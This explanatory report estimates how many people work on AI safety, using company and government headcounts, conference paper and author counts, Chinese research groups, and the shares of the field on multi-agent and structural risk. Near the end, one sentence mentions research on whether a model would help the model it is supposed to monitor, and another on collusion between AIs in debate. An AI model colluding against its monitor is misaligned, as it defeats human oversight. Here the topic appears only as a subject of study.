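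Theory lost its largest group when MIRI, which had 11 research staff in 2022, turned to governance and advocacy. MIRI accounts for ten of the 18 people McAleese lists under agent foundations. The AI Security Institute has since put 5 to 10 FTEs on a new theoretical agenda, which seeks proofs that a safety method would work given enough data and computing power. That roughly makes up for the number of researchers lost, though the new ones work on a different subject. Theory's share was therefore small in 2025 more because other subfields grew than because the number of theorists collapsed.

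## Counts of safety staff inside AI companies and governments

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish how many people they have working on safety. The best-known outside count, from March 2026, is 373 safety staff at those three companies and Elon Musk's xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees (about 3%). McAleese's 2025 tables have only 85 technical researchers at the three larger companies. Hiring between the two dates explains a small part of the difference. Most of it probably comes from the 2026 count's wider definition of safety work and from people McAleese missed.

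### The Glass.ai count

Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked the companies for their figures. When they declined, Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, for an estimate. According to the full column, which Mint republished, the firm searched for people who did safety-related work by crawling LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources.

Glass.ai defined that work broadly, including aligning AI systems with human values, keeping them secure, and preventing chatbots from sending users into psychosis. The firm also counted safety "fellows" on temporary contracts, people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", and participants in bug bounties. Bug bounties usually pay outsiders to report flaws, so some of the 373 may not be among the 11,000 employees.

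Other errors make the count too low. A researcher with a vague title who doesn't mention safety online is almost impossible to find this way, and Olson acknowledged that the count probably missed some relevant staff at each company.

The figure for total employees looks about right. OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026, Olson gives about 4,000 for DeepMind, and Anthropic's growth rate implies it had about 3,200 at the time. Those add up to about 11,700 without xAI, and the safety share is still about 3%.

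OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to give better ones. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety work was part of all its key teams. xAI didn't respond.

The companies may well be right that the count is too low, but safety staff would still be a small share of the total unless the error were very large. They would make up 10% of the 11,000 only if Glass.ai had missed two-thirds of them.

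Olson treats the small share as a sign that the companies don't give safety the priority they claim. But two of the column's examples show why headcount is a poor measure of influence. One person wrote most of the "constitution" that sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, and about a dozen people did most of the work on protein folding that won DeepMind's chief executive a Nobel Prize.

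### Why it is four times McAleese's figure

Part of the difference between 85 and 373 can be worked out, at least roughly.

| Step | People added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's technical staff at Anthropic (40), DeepMind (30) and OpenAI (15) | | 85 |
| Ten governance staff at each of the three | 30 | 115 |
| Six months of growth | 50 | 165 |
| Staff reported by xAI in July 2025 | 4 | 169 |
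| Unexplained | 204 | 373 |

McAleese listed ten governance staff each at OpenAI and DeepMind. The table also uses ten for Anthropic, which is an assumption. Another assumption is that each company's safety staff grew as fast as its whole workforce, which multiplied each year by 2.7 at Anthropic, 2 at OpenAI and 1.4 at DeepMind. These rates are generous compared with the 21% a year that McAleese fitted to technical researchers. At 21%, six months of growth would add only 12 safety staff and leave 242 people unexplained.

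Under the generous assumption, Anthropic accounts for 37 of the unexplained 204, and the other three companies for 167. McAleese's estimate of 15 people at OpenAI is particularly hard to believe. OpenAI listed seven safety subteams and projects in late 2025, so 15 people would be about two for each. Some people probably work on several, but a few areas, such as interpretability and dangerous-capability evaluations, are large enough to occupy a whole team.

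Much of the gap at OpenAI is probably due to people missing from the count. McAleese estimated the size of the companies' teams partly from their published research, so a team that published little would have looked smaller than it was. McAleese also meant to include only teams that worked on technical safety full time.

The wider definition must explain some of the rest. An engineer who builds a filter against abusive content, or a specialist who protects a model from theft, could be in Glass.ai's count but not in McAleese's. Olson's column has a separate figure only for Anthropic, so outsiders can't work out how many of the 204 do this kind of work.

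### What companies report when asked

Some AI companies have reported numbers in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute, which grades AI companies on safety about twice a year, asks them for the number of full-time equivalent researchers and research engineers in teams that focus mainly on technical safety. Companies are supposed to count each person once, under their main team, and to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research.

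| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No number | No number | No number |
| Anthropic | No response | No number | No number |
| Google DeepMind | No response | No number | No number |
| Meta | No response | No response | No number |
| xAI | 4 | No number | No response |
| Z.ai | Confidential | 20 to 30 | More than 10 |

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), xAI reported three safety engineers and one person in product safety. The three engineers worked on both long-term research and improvements to current models, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules). The expert reviewers for the 2026 *AI Safety Index* found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The company hadn't answered that year's survey, so it is unclear whether the four people had left.

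The answers from Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu, show how much a headcount can depend on which teams are included. For the December 2025 edition, Z.ai reported 20 to 30 people in its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. In 2026 it reported "10+" in a single Safety Center that worked on product safety, including jailbreak prevention and classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests or answers). Z.ai may have reduced its safety staff, but leaving out the post-training team could explain the whole difference.

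OpenAI and Anthropic answered the same question by naming their teams. OpenAI's 2026 list has eight entries, including chain-of-thought interpretability (studying a model's written reasoning) and automating alignment research. Anthropic's includes alignment science, interpretability, safeguards, and a team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The lists show what kinds of research the companies do, but not how many people do it, because a named team can have three people or fifty.

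The companies' refusal to give numbers weakens their objection to Glass.ai's count. The survey question leaves out safety work done by product teams, so a company could fairly think its answer would look too low. But the survey also lets companies explain the purpose of each team, so Anthropic and OpenAI could have given the number for their safety teams and noted that it excludes product teams' work.

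### Securities filings and computing power

Anthropic's preparations to go public haven't produced a safety headcount either. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the draft prospectus has about 80 pages on risks and calls safety work "resource-intensive", but gives no figure for spending on it.

Anthropic's prospectus gave a total of about 5,300 employees. Six days later, on 1 November 2026, a Fortune report still gave an old figure of more than 2,500, which The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* cited. Journalists can be off by half on a published total, so an outside estimate of an unpublished part of it, such as the number of safety staff, should have a wide margin of error.

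Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company called the figure conservative because work that advanced safety and capability equally counted as capability.

The 6% can't be converted into a number of people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. A theorist may need almost no computing power, while someone who trains deliberately flawed models to study them may need a lot. The 119 safety staff were roughly 4% of Anthropic's estimated workforce in March, but that workforce includes every department, while the 6% is a share of research alone.

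Safety made up 12% of the research carried out by AI itself. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, nearly six times the number of people the company employed a month later. Agents and employees aren't equivalent, and most of the agents were presumably not working on safety, but even a perfect staff count would now miss a substantial part of the company's safety research.

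### Departures and dissolved teams

Departures are much better documented than team sizes, because researchers who leave often explain why in public. The most famous case is OpenAI's Superalignment team. When OpenAI announced the team in 2023, it promised to use 20% of its computing power for safety research. Within a year, team leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

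More safety staff left their companies in early 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, had left the company, complaining of constant pressure to "set aside what matters most". At about the same time, Andrea Vallone, who had founded OpenAI's Model Policy research team, moved to Anthropic's alignment team, which Leike now led.

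These cases are better evidence about working conditions than about headcount. When Leike and Vallone moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, the industry total stayed the same. Closing a team also doesn't mean that everyone in it stops doing safety work, since some of the Superalignment team's research continued elsewhere in OpenAI. News reports cover people who resign in protest far more than people who join, so a list of departures would make even a growing team seem to be shrinking.

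Vallone's move could still change some of the counts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, Vallone's last major subject at OpenAI was how models should respond to users who become emotionally dependent on them or show signs of mental distress. That is safety work by Glass.ai's definition, but a count limited to existential risk would probably exclude it, though it would include someone on Anthropic's alignment team. Such a move can raise a count of safety staff even though the person already worked on safety.

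### Government institutes

Government offices publish more about their staff, but not always consistently. One page of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) website lists "100+" technical staff, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy. Another page, which carried news from February 2026, still listed "over 30 technical staff". The lower number is almost certainly left over from an earlier stage of hiring. Anyone compiling a list of organisations from staff pages could have used it by mistake.

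The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) gives the institute roughly 100 employees in all, which doesn't quite agree with either page. Perhaps the reporter applied the technical figure to the whole staff. The institute's own number is more reliable for technical staff, although some of them may be engineers who maintain its systems and wouldn't count as researchers elsewhere.

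McAleese had estimated 75 people at the institute, 50 of them technical. If the official figure is right, the technical estimate was too low by at least half, or became so within months. In early 2026 the institute was also funding 60 outside projects on alignment. The researchers on those projects mostly work at universities and other organisations, so the institute's headcount wouldn't include them, and many may not be included in any other headcount either.

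McAleese's figure for the European AI Office was 50. When the European Commission set up the office in May 2024, it planned to employ more than 140 people there, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. Only one of the office's five units was specifically for AI safety. If the planned staff were divided evenly among the units, the safety unit would have about 28 people, so 50 is a reasonable compromise between counting only that unit and counting the whole office.

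The estimate of 10 for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the hardest of the three to check. The centre belongs to a much larger standards agency, whose other specialists could help the centre without being on its staff. OpenAI reported that the centre tested GPT-5 for hacking and biological risks before release, but such tests don't show how many people ran them.

These corrections raise the 2025 total for the whole field moderately, from about 1,100 to 1,400. They replace McAleese's count of 105 people at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI with Glass.ai's 373, and the UK institute's 50 technical staff with 100. The new total relies partly on a broader definition and later dates, but it is still well short of the "few thousand" that 80,000 Hours estimates.

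### Safety work spread across product teams

Safety staff are hard to count because, as Anthropic objects, safety isn't confined to one department. Suppose a company has 2,000 technical employees, of whom 100 are on safety teams and work only on safety. The other 1,900 spend an average of 5% of their time on it, for example by fixing a model's tendency to invent facts or by checking whether a new feature helps hackers. The company could truthfully report 100 dedicated safety staff, 195 full-time equivalents, or, if all its technical employees do some safety work, 2,000 people.

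| What the company counts | Safety staff |
|---|---|
| People whose main team is a safety team | 100 |
| Full-time equivalents | 195 |
| Everyone who does some safety work | 2,000 |

An outsider may be able to find most of the first group by reading staff profiles. The other 95 full-time equivalents are small parts of many people's weeks, which job titles don't show. Post-training makes counting harder still, because the same work often makes a model both safer and more useful. The agenda reviews put routine post-training at 1,000 or more full-time equivalents in 2024, so the choice of whether to count it as safety work could change the total by more than the number of safety researchers Glass.ai found.

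Companies also get safety work from people they don't employ. OpenAI had GPT-5 tested by the British and American government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and several other outside groups. A company's safety headcount could fall if it paid for more outside testing, or rise if it brought that testing in-house, even if the total amount of testing stayed the same.

To settle the question, a company would have to publish at least two numbers for the same date. One is the number of people in its safety teams, with each person counted once, as the Future of Life Institute asked. The other is an estimate of safety work elsewhere in the company, in full-time equivalents, based on time records or a staff survey. Both should separate long-term research from product safety and ordinary information security, and employees from fellows and contractors. The company would also need to give its total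 research staff, and recalculate earlier years whenever it reorganised its teams, so that renaming a department could not be mistaken for hiring.

Someone outside the company would then have to check the numbers. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to internal data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a commitment to do this even if competitors don't. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes measuring AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power, but not the number of safety staff. The evaluators could check staff numbers too if Anthropic added them to these measurements.

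Publishing these figures would give companies a reason to stretch the definition of safety staff, since they could improve the ratio simply by moving a post-training team into the safety division. Anthropic's rule for classifying computing power counts work that serves safety and capability equally as capability work. Applying that rule to people would limit the stretching, but it would also leave out some engineers whose work does make models safer.

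## Papers and authors as a check on the headcounts

Research papers offer a separate check on the headcounts because anyone can look up their names and dates. Counting people who have published on safety gives a much higher total than counting staff at listed organisations. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found 9,634 people who had written about safety but not ethics at major conferences since 2020, while McAleese's corrected 2025 table has 604 technical staff. Most of the 9,634 wrote only one such paper, though. Depending on how long they spent on it and on what counts as safety, they could amount to between about 120 and 1,600 full-time equivalents.

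Searching paper titles and abstracts can identify the kind of academics that readers found missing from the 2025 list, such as a professor with no ties to the AI safety community or a doctoral student in Shanghai who tests whether chatbots refuse dangerous requests.

An author isn't an FTE, since one person may have spent a year on a paper and another an afternoon. Author counts also leave out policy advisers and others who seldom publish.

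### Safety papers at ten conferences

For *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language processing and three AI ethics. A DeepSeek language model sorted every paper into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, favouring safety or ethics in unclear cases. A second DeepSeek model then reviewed the 3,172 safety candidates and dropped those in which safety was a side issue, leaving 2,182.

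| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The second row is Silva's total minus the other years. The number of safety papers grew 38-fold in five years, or about 107% a year. The conferences also grew, by 24% a year, so safety's share of conference papers is a fairer measure. That share grew 13-fold, or 67% a year.

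Some of that growth comes from how Silva defined safety. Research on fooling an AI system with doctored inputs counts as safety if the system is a language model, but as reliability if it is a narrow image-recognition model. Someone who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would enter the count without changing profession. The rule makes sense because a chatbot can do more kinds of damage, but it means the growth partly reflects machine-learning researchers switching to language models.

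Classifier errors are a smaller worry. Silva ran samples through a second model from a different company, and the two models agreed on 98% of papers in the first step. They agreed on only 85% about whether the concern was central enough to keep a paper, and much of that agreement could be chance because most papers pass. But the count rises in the same way with or without this filter, so the filter can't have created the trend.

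Silva mainly asked whose harms safety researchers study, and none of the 2,182 abstracts names Black communities. Silva's definition puts most work on social bias under ethics, but that can't fully explain the result, since safety papers could still have mentioned the people affected.

By subject, 35% of the safety papers are on interpretability, 19% on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 18% on alignment training. The interpretability share is close to the one in Arb Research's 2025 list. Agent foundations stayed about the same size, with six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, as calculated from its percentage shares. Its share fell from 18% to 0.6% because the number of papers on other subjects grew, so Silva's statement that it almost disappeared is true only of its share.

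Paper counts are a poor guide to the number of people in some other subfields. Silva found two papers on AI control in six years and 11 on dangerous-capability evaluations, although McAleese counted 100 people at just three evaluation organisations. Much of this work is published as online reports, and Silva's corpus excludes those as well as preprints and workshop papers. Governance accounts for only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, while 45% of the people in McAleese's 2025 tables are non-technical. Silva classed another 183 papers on governance and law as ethics.

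### Converting authors into full-time equivalents

To find out how often safety and ethics researchers work together, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. Some keywords, such as "testing", are very broad, and in a trial on papers with known subjects, the safety list had a false-positive rate of 41%. They therefore used Google's Gemini model to remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

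| | Safety only | Ethics only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paper | 8,401 | 6,261 | 1,464 | 16,126 |
| Two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 4,564 |
| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 20,690 |

The first row is the third row minus the second. Of the safety-only authors, 87% had only one paper in the collection. Many of them were probably students, or specialists in something else who helped a colleague.

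The conversion below is an illustration, not an estimate, because Roytburg and Miller didn't ask anyone how they spent their time. It treats a one-paper author as having worked on safety in only one of the six years, and a repeat author as having worked on it in all six:

FTEs = (8,401 × s₁) / 6 + 1,233 × s₂

where s₁ is the share of one working year that a one-paper author spent on safety, and s₂ is the share of every year that a repeat author spent on it.

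| Assumption | s₁ | s₂ | Average FTEs, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time | 10% | 25% | about 450 |
| More time | 50% | 75% | about 1,600 |

The lower result falls between McAleese's technical counts of 277 for 2022 and 604 for 2025. The higher result is 2.7 times the 2025 count. Both results are averages over six years in which the field grew quickly, so the figures for 2025 alone would be higher.

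The two results also leave out everyone who wrote about both safety and ethics. This group includes just over half of all repeat authors, and probably some of the most productive people in the field. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keyword, and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a full-time safety researcher with ten papers could end up in this group because one abstract used that word.

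### What counts as a safety paper

Silva found 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers in both collections. The two classifications mostly agree about ethics. But of the 1,882 shared papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva classified only 27% as safety in the first step. The rest went under general machine learning (32%), reliability (31%) and ethics (10%).

If authors divide in the same proportions as papers, Silva's narrower definition reduces the illustrative estimate from 450–1,600 FTEs to about 120–440. The choice of definition therefore changes the estimate as much as the choice between the two assumptions about time does. Neither definition matches the one McAleese used in 2022, which was limited to existential risk.

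Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, used an even broader definition. In November 2023 they searched two academic databases for papers on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential papers. After reading the results, they kept 383 papers that cited a need for safe AI as a motivation and had lessons that applied beyond one narrow application.

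A large part of that literature is on safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error while avoiding dangerous errors, such as a robot arm hitting the person next to it. The largest group of papers is about noise and outliers, for example classifiers that still work when some of their training data is mislabelled. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, includes the papers on existential risk and on whether an AI system would let people correct it.

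Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that AI safety belongs with older kinds of safety engineering, such as aviation safety, and that equating it with existential risk excludes people who do this work. Their argument is a good reason to define the field broadly when deciding which researchers should talk to each other. A broad definition is less useful for measuring neglectedness, since an engineer who makes a classifier robust to mislabelled photographs may contribute little to keeping a much more capable system under control.

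Despite using a broad definition, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh counted 383 papers, fewer than the 580 that Silva found for 2024 alone. Their count is lower because they stopped before the steepest growth and read the papers themselves. They also left out the Alignment Forum, the main source for McAleese's 80 "other" researchers in 2022.

### Leech's estimate of the academic contribution

Gavin Leech tried to measure academic work in 2020 without counting papers at all. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech started from an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, then multiplied it by the share of their work that might help with the long-term problem of controlling very capable AI:

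share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work on capabilities, and S is the share on short-term safety. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps long-term safety. Leech then discounted the result by 80%, assuming that an hour of adjacent academic work does a fifth as much good as an hour aimed directly at the problem.

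With invented values of 80% for C, 5% for S, 5% for CS and 10% for SL, the share is 0.9%. That is equivalent to 810 of 90,000 academics, or 162 after the discount. SL multiplies both terms, so raising it from 10% to 50% makes the result five times as large. Researchers disagree most about SL. Some think making today's systems reliable is good practice for controlling future ones, while others think the two problems have little in common.

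Leech concluded that academics outside the effective altruism community contributed at least about as much as those inside it. Leech was confident that the outside contribution was notable, but not in any particular number, and warned readers not to trust the model's average results. Hilton's figure of 580 technical FTEs for 2022 came from an adaptation of this method.

One commenter thought that people trying to do something else would seldom solve the core problems, and credited the effective altruism side with about 70% of the valuable work so far. Another pointed out that counting adjacent academics would make almost any problem look less neglected. For example, thousands of academics study animals, but that doesn't mean animal welfare gets plenty of attention. This is a strong objection to adding adjacent academics to a headcount at full weight. Leech's discount partly answers it, but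 the discounted figure measures useful effort rather than the number of people.

Leech also made a small direct count of people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and knew 37 of 94 to be working full time. That falls between Todd's figure of 30 researchers for 2017 and Vox's 50 for 2020, although all three figures draw on much the same community.

### Papers from companies and universities

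A paper with authors at several institutions can be counted more than once. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by dividing credit for each paper among its authors. If two of a paper's ten authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for a fifth of the paper.

One study collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. After a keyword search, an OpenAI model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

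| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 795 | 383 |
| After dividing papers among authors | 438 | 255 |
| Safety share of all generative AI papers, after dividing | 12% | 17% |

Dividing credit for each paper equally among its authors reduces the universities' total by 45% and the companies' by 33%. This would also help anyone converting papers into FTEs, because a ten-author paper would no longer count as ten people's work. But it doesn't account for how much time each author spent on the paper.

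The model also sorted the papers into eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment before release, risks after release, ethics and bias, agents, interpretability, policy and governance, and privacy and security. The companies' papers were mostly on alignment and testing, and few were on policy or agents. University researchers did far more of the work on ethics and bias than the companies did.

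Paper counts make the companies look small. Strauss and colleagues counted 62 papers on generative AI from Anthropic and 878 from Carnegie Mellon University, but the Anthropic papers averaged 131 citations and the Carnegie Mellon papers 19. OpenAlex, the database that supplied most of the papers, had none from Anthropic, so they collected those from the company's website. They found only four papers on moderation and filtering, work that Glass.ai's staff count would probably include.

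Companies may also publish less as they grow. Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues suggest that it was holding back research for competitive reasons. Its workforce was growing by about 40% a year around that time, so a count of papers would have wrongly suggested that the lab was shrinking.

### Chinese research groups

In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI named 11 key research groups in China, whereas McAleese's technical table for 2025 lists only one group there. Concordia AI also counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety (the safety of the most capable models) over the previous six months.

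Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition of the report in July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), that edition counts 28 key research groups, and 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. The monthly number of papers grew by roughly 80% a year from early 2024 to April 2026. That rate is approximate because it compares a six-month average with a single month, and submissions bunch up before conference deadlines.

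Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities, which helps explain why a list of safety organisations would miss them. Nick Corvino argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk that China has little philanthropic money for independent safety research and few established full-time jobs in it. Researchers there have more reason to stay in a general computer science department than to found an organisation like METR or Redwood.

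If the one Chinese group McAleese counted is among the 28, the other 27 would add 135 people at five each, the typical size of a technical organisation in the table. At ten each, they would add 270, or 45% of the 604. Both figures are guesses, because university groups include many students and part-timers, and some of the 28 may have formed after McAleese's count. Still, China alone could account for much of the 50% to 100% that one reader wanted to add to the 2025 total.

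### Growth and size compared with the headcounts

Both kinds of count show that the field grew quickly after 2022, with a sharp rise around 2024. The number of safety papers at the ten conferences in Silva's count more than tripled in 2024, and 15 of the technical organisations in McAleese's table were founded that year.

The number of safety papers grew faster than the headcounts. The conferences accepted 126 safety papers in 2021 and 2022 combined, so even if all of them came in 2022, the annual number rose at least tenfold by 2025. McAleese's technical headcount roughly doubled or tripled over the same three years, depending on whether the 80 "others" count. Larger conferences explain some of the difference, but the share of papers on safety also rose more than fourfold. Most likely, the rest came from researchers already working on machine learning who took up safety topics once chatbots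 became the main thing to study, which added papers but no staff at safety organisations.

The counts disagree most about size, and the papers are good evidence that the lists are incomplete. Roytburg and Miller's collection has 3.2 different authors for every paper. If the same ratio holds for the 1,282 safety papers from 2025, those papers had at least 4,100 author credits. To account for them all, McAleese's 604 technical staff would have had to average about seven papers each at these ten conferences that year, and many of them work at places that rarely publish there. People outside the listed organisations must have written most of the papers.

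It is much harder to say how many of those people work on safety full time. Matching the authors' names and employers against McAleese's organisations, starting with the repeat authors, would narrow it down. Someone who publishes on safety every year from a department that isn't on any list is a much stronger candidate for the headcount than someone with one paper on jailbreaks.

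## How many people work on multi-agent and structural risks

In most of the published counts, about 2% to 4% of technical safety researchers work on multi-agent risk, or between 7 and 65 people. Structural risk is harder to measure because most of the people who study it work in governance, and no count breaks down governance staff by the kind of risk they study. Anywhere from 4% to 30% of the whole field could be working on structural risk. The latest figures are for 2025, before several incidents in 2026 drew attention to groups of AI agents.

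### Multi-agent work in each count

These headcounts don't include shares for multi-agent work, so the table below adds up the relevant rows from each list. The 2023 figures come from Gavin Leech, the 2024 figures from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, and the second set of 2025 figures from Arb Research. All totals exclude routine post-training.

| Count | Who is included | FTEs | Share of technical work |
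|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, 2022 | Conitzer's lab 3, Alignment of Complex Systems 2, Encultured AI 2 | 7 | 2.5% of 277 |
| 2023 review | Center on Long-Term Risk 15, Conitzer's lab 7 | 22 | 4.4% of about 500 |
| 2024 review | Center on Long-Term Risk 10–50, pluralistic alignment 10–50, Conitzer's lab 1–10 | 21–110 | 3.8% of 550 to 8.1% of 1,350 |
| McAleese, 2025 | Conitzer's lab 8, Alignment of Complex Systems 5, Softmax 3 | 16 | 2.5% of 649 |
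| 2025 review | Six agendas under the heading "multi-agent first" | 40–65 | 3.5% of 1,142 to 2.3% of 2,872 |

Vincent Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon University works on game theory for AI systems. The Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague studies how groups of people and AI systems behave. Softmax, a start-up, works on aligning AIs with each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk tries to make future AI systems cooperative because it fears that conflict between them could cause suffering on an enormous scale.

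In McAleese's tables, the number of people more than doubled in three years, but so did the rest of the technical field, so the share stayed at 2.5%. With so few people, the steady share could easily be luck. McAleese's low and high estimates for the three groups in 2022 add up to 5 and 21 people, or 1.8% and 7.6% of the technical total. In 2025, McAleese labelled only Conitzer's lab and Softmax as "multi-agent alignment" and put Alignment of Complex Systems under "interdisciplinary". Counting only the groups labelled "multi-agent alignment" gives 11 people, or 1.7%. With the total corrected to 604 active researchers, the 2025 shares become 2.6% and 1.8%.

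The reviews give higher shares mainly because of the Center on Long-Term Risk. Leech put it at 15 people, while McAleese gave it five in both years and listed it as non-technical. The 2024 range of 10 to 50 is too wide to show whether the centre had grown. If the centre and Conitzer's lab had as many people in 2024 as in 2023, they would make up 1.6% to 4% of that year's total.

The drop from as much as 8.1% in 2024 to between 2% and 4% in 2025 is poor evidence of a decline, because the centre no longer had its own entry in 2025 and its researchers appeared under several other agendas.

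### What the labels cover

Three of the six "multi-agent first" agendas are about many people rather than many AIs. The problems they study would arise even if the only AI were a chatbot serving a divided country. One agenda is about how an AI system should take account of different cultures and communities. Another is about making AI fit the roles and practices of good human institutions, such as those of an adviser or a collaborator. The third is about working out an AI's values from what citizens would agree to in an ideal debate.

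These three agendas account for 15 to 30 of the 40 to 65 FTEs. A fourth, with 5 to 10 FTEs, covers topics ranging from AI economies to conflicting drives inside one AI. Only the remaining two, one on theory and one on tools, are clearly about AI systems interacting with each other. Together they have 20 to 25 FTEs, or 0.9% to 1.8% of the total.

Even 20 may be too many, because the entries for the theory agenda, *Theory for aligning multiple AIs*, and for tools name the same five people: Lewis Hammond, Emery Cooper, Alan Chan, Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer. If the two estimates mostly describe one group, the total is closer to 10 or 15.

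The estimate of 20 may also be too low. The theory entry gives an estimate of 10 FTEs but lists 11 papers and essays with 62 different authors in total. For 10 to be right, the average author would have to spend about a sixth of their working time on the subject. That is plausible for professors with other interests, but the reviewers had no way of measuring it. Of the 62 authors, 44 wrote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, and many of them contributed only a little or gave advice.

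The affiliations in that report show where a count by organisation misses people. Seven of its authors list Google DeepMind. If five of the 30 DeepMind researchers whom McAleese filed under "miscellaneous" worked on multi-agent risk, the count would rise from 16 to 21. Other authors work at universities in Bonn, Stirling, Teesside and Waterloo, none of which are on McAleese's technical list.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report, is also missing from McAleese's lists. Leech counted three staff there in 2023, which understates its contribution because it mainly supports other people's research. Its listed resources of £2.4 million would pay about 30 researchers for a year at £80,000 each. Some of the people it funds work at places McAleese counted, such as Conitzer's lab, so adding 30 to the total would count some people twice.

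Other multi-agent research is counted under single-system agendas that use several AIs, such as debate. Hammond and colleagues list collusion between those AIs as one way such methods can fail. An AI control researcher might study whether a model would help the model it is supposed to monitor. That is research on collusion, but every count would classify it as AI control.

### Structural risk

Formation Research, with two people (0.3% of the technical total), is the only group in McAleese's technical table for 2025 that clearly works on structural risk. It studies lock-in, the danger that AI could help make a harmful political or economic order permanent. The annual reviews don't help with this count because they deliberately exclude governance. Leech's reason was that such work gets attention anyway.

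Some people who work on structural risk don't consider themselves technical researchers, even when they appear on a technical list. Someone who works on collective intelligence (helping groups of people think and coordinate better) told the 2024 reviewers that the work was "not really" technical AI safety. The work aimed partly to prevent somebody else from deploying an unsafe superintelligence first, which is a racing problem and therefore a structural one.

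Most people working on structural risks must therefore be among the 489 in McAleese's non-technical table. But McAleese labelled organisations by what they do, such as governance or advocacy, not by the risks they address. The same institute might employ one analyst who studies how countries could agree not to race each other, which is work on structural risk, and another who writes rules for testing whether models can help make biological weapons, which is not.

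The table can still give rough limits. A strict rule would include only groups that work mainly on structural risks, and choosing them takes some judgement.

| Group | Structural subject | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Objectives Institute | Using AI to make institutions more accountable | 16 |
| AI Now Institute | The power of technology companies | 15 |
| Forethought | How AI could concentrate power | 8 |
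| Formation Research | Lock-in | 2 |
| Total | | 41 |

These 41 people are 3.8% of the 1,093 in both tables. A looser rule that also counts everyone else at organisations McAleese labelled as governance or advocacy would raise the total to 328, or 30%.

The true number is probably well inside these limits. The strict rule leaves out all 40 people at the Centre for the Governance of AI, some of whom surely study competition between companies or countries. The loose rule includes 85 people at the European AI Office and the British and American government institutes, whose main job is to test models or apply rules to them. Without those offices and the advocacy groups, the loose rule's total is 164, or 15%.

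Counting more university researchers could raise all of these figures. A reader of McAleese's analysis mentioned a "gigantic literature" in the social sciences on governing AI, and few of the people writing it work for an organisation on the list.

### A narrow and a broad recount

Multi-agent work can be counted again in a similar way. The narrow rule below includes only groups or agendas that focus mainly on interactions between AI systems. The broad rule adds work on plural human values and on methods that use one AI to check or supervise another.

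| | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent, McAleese 2025 | 11 of 604 (1.8%) | 54 of 628 (8.6%) |
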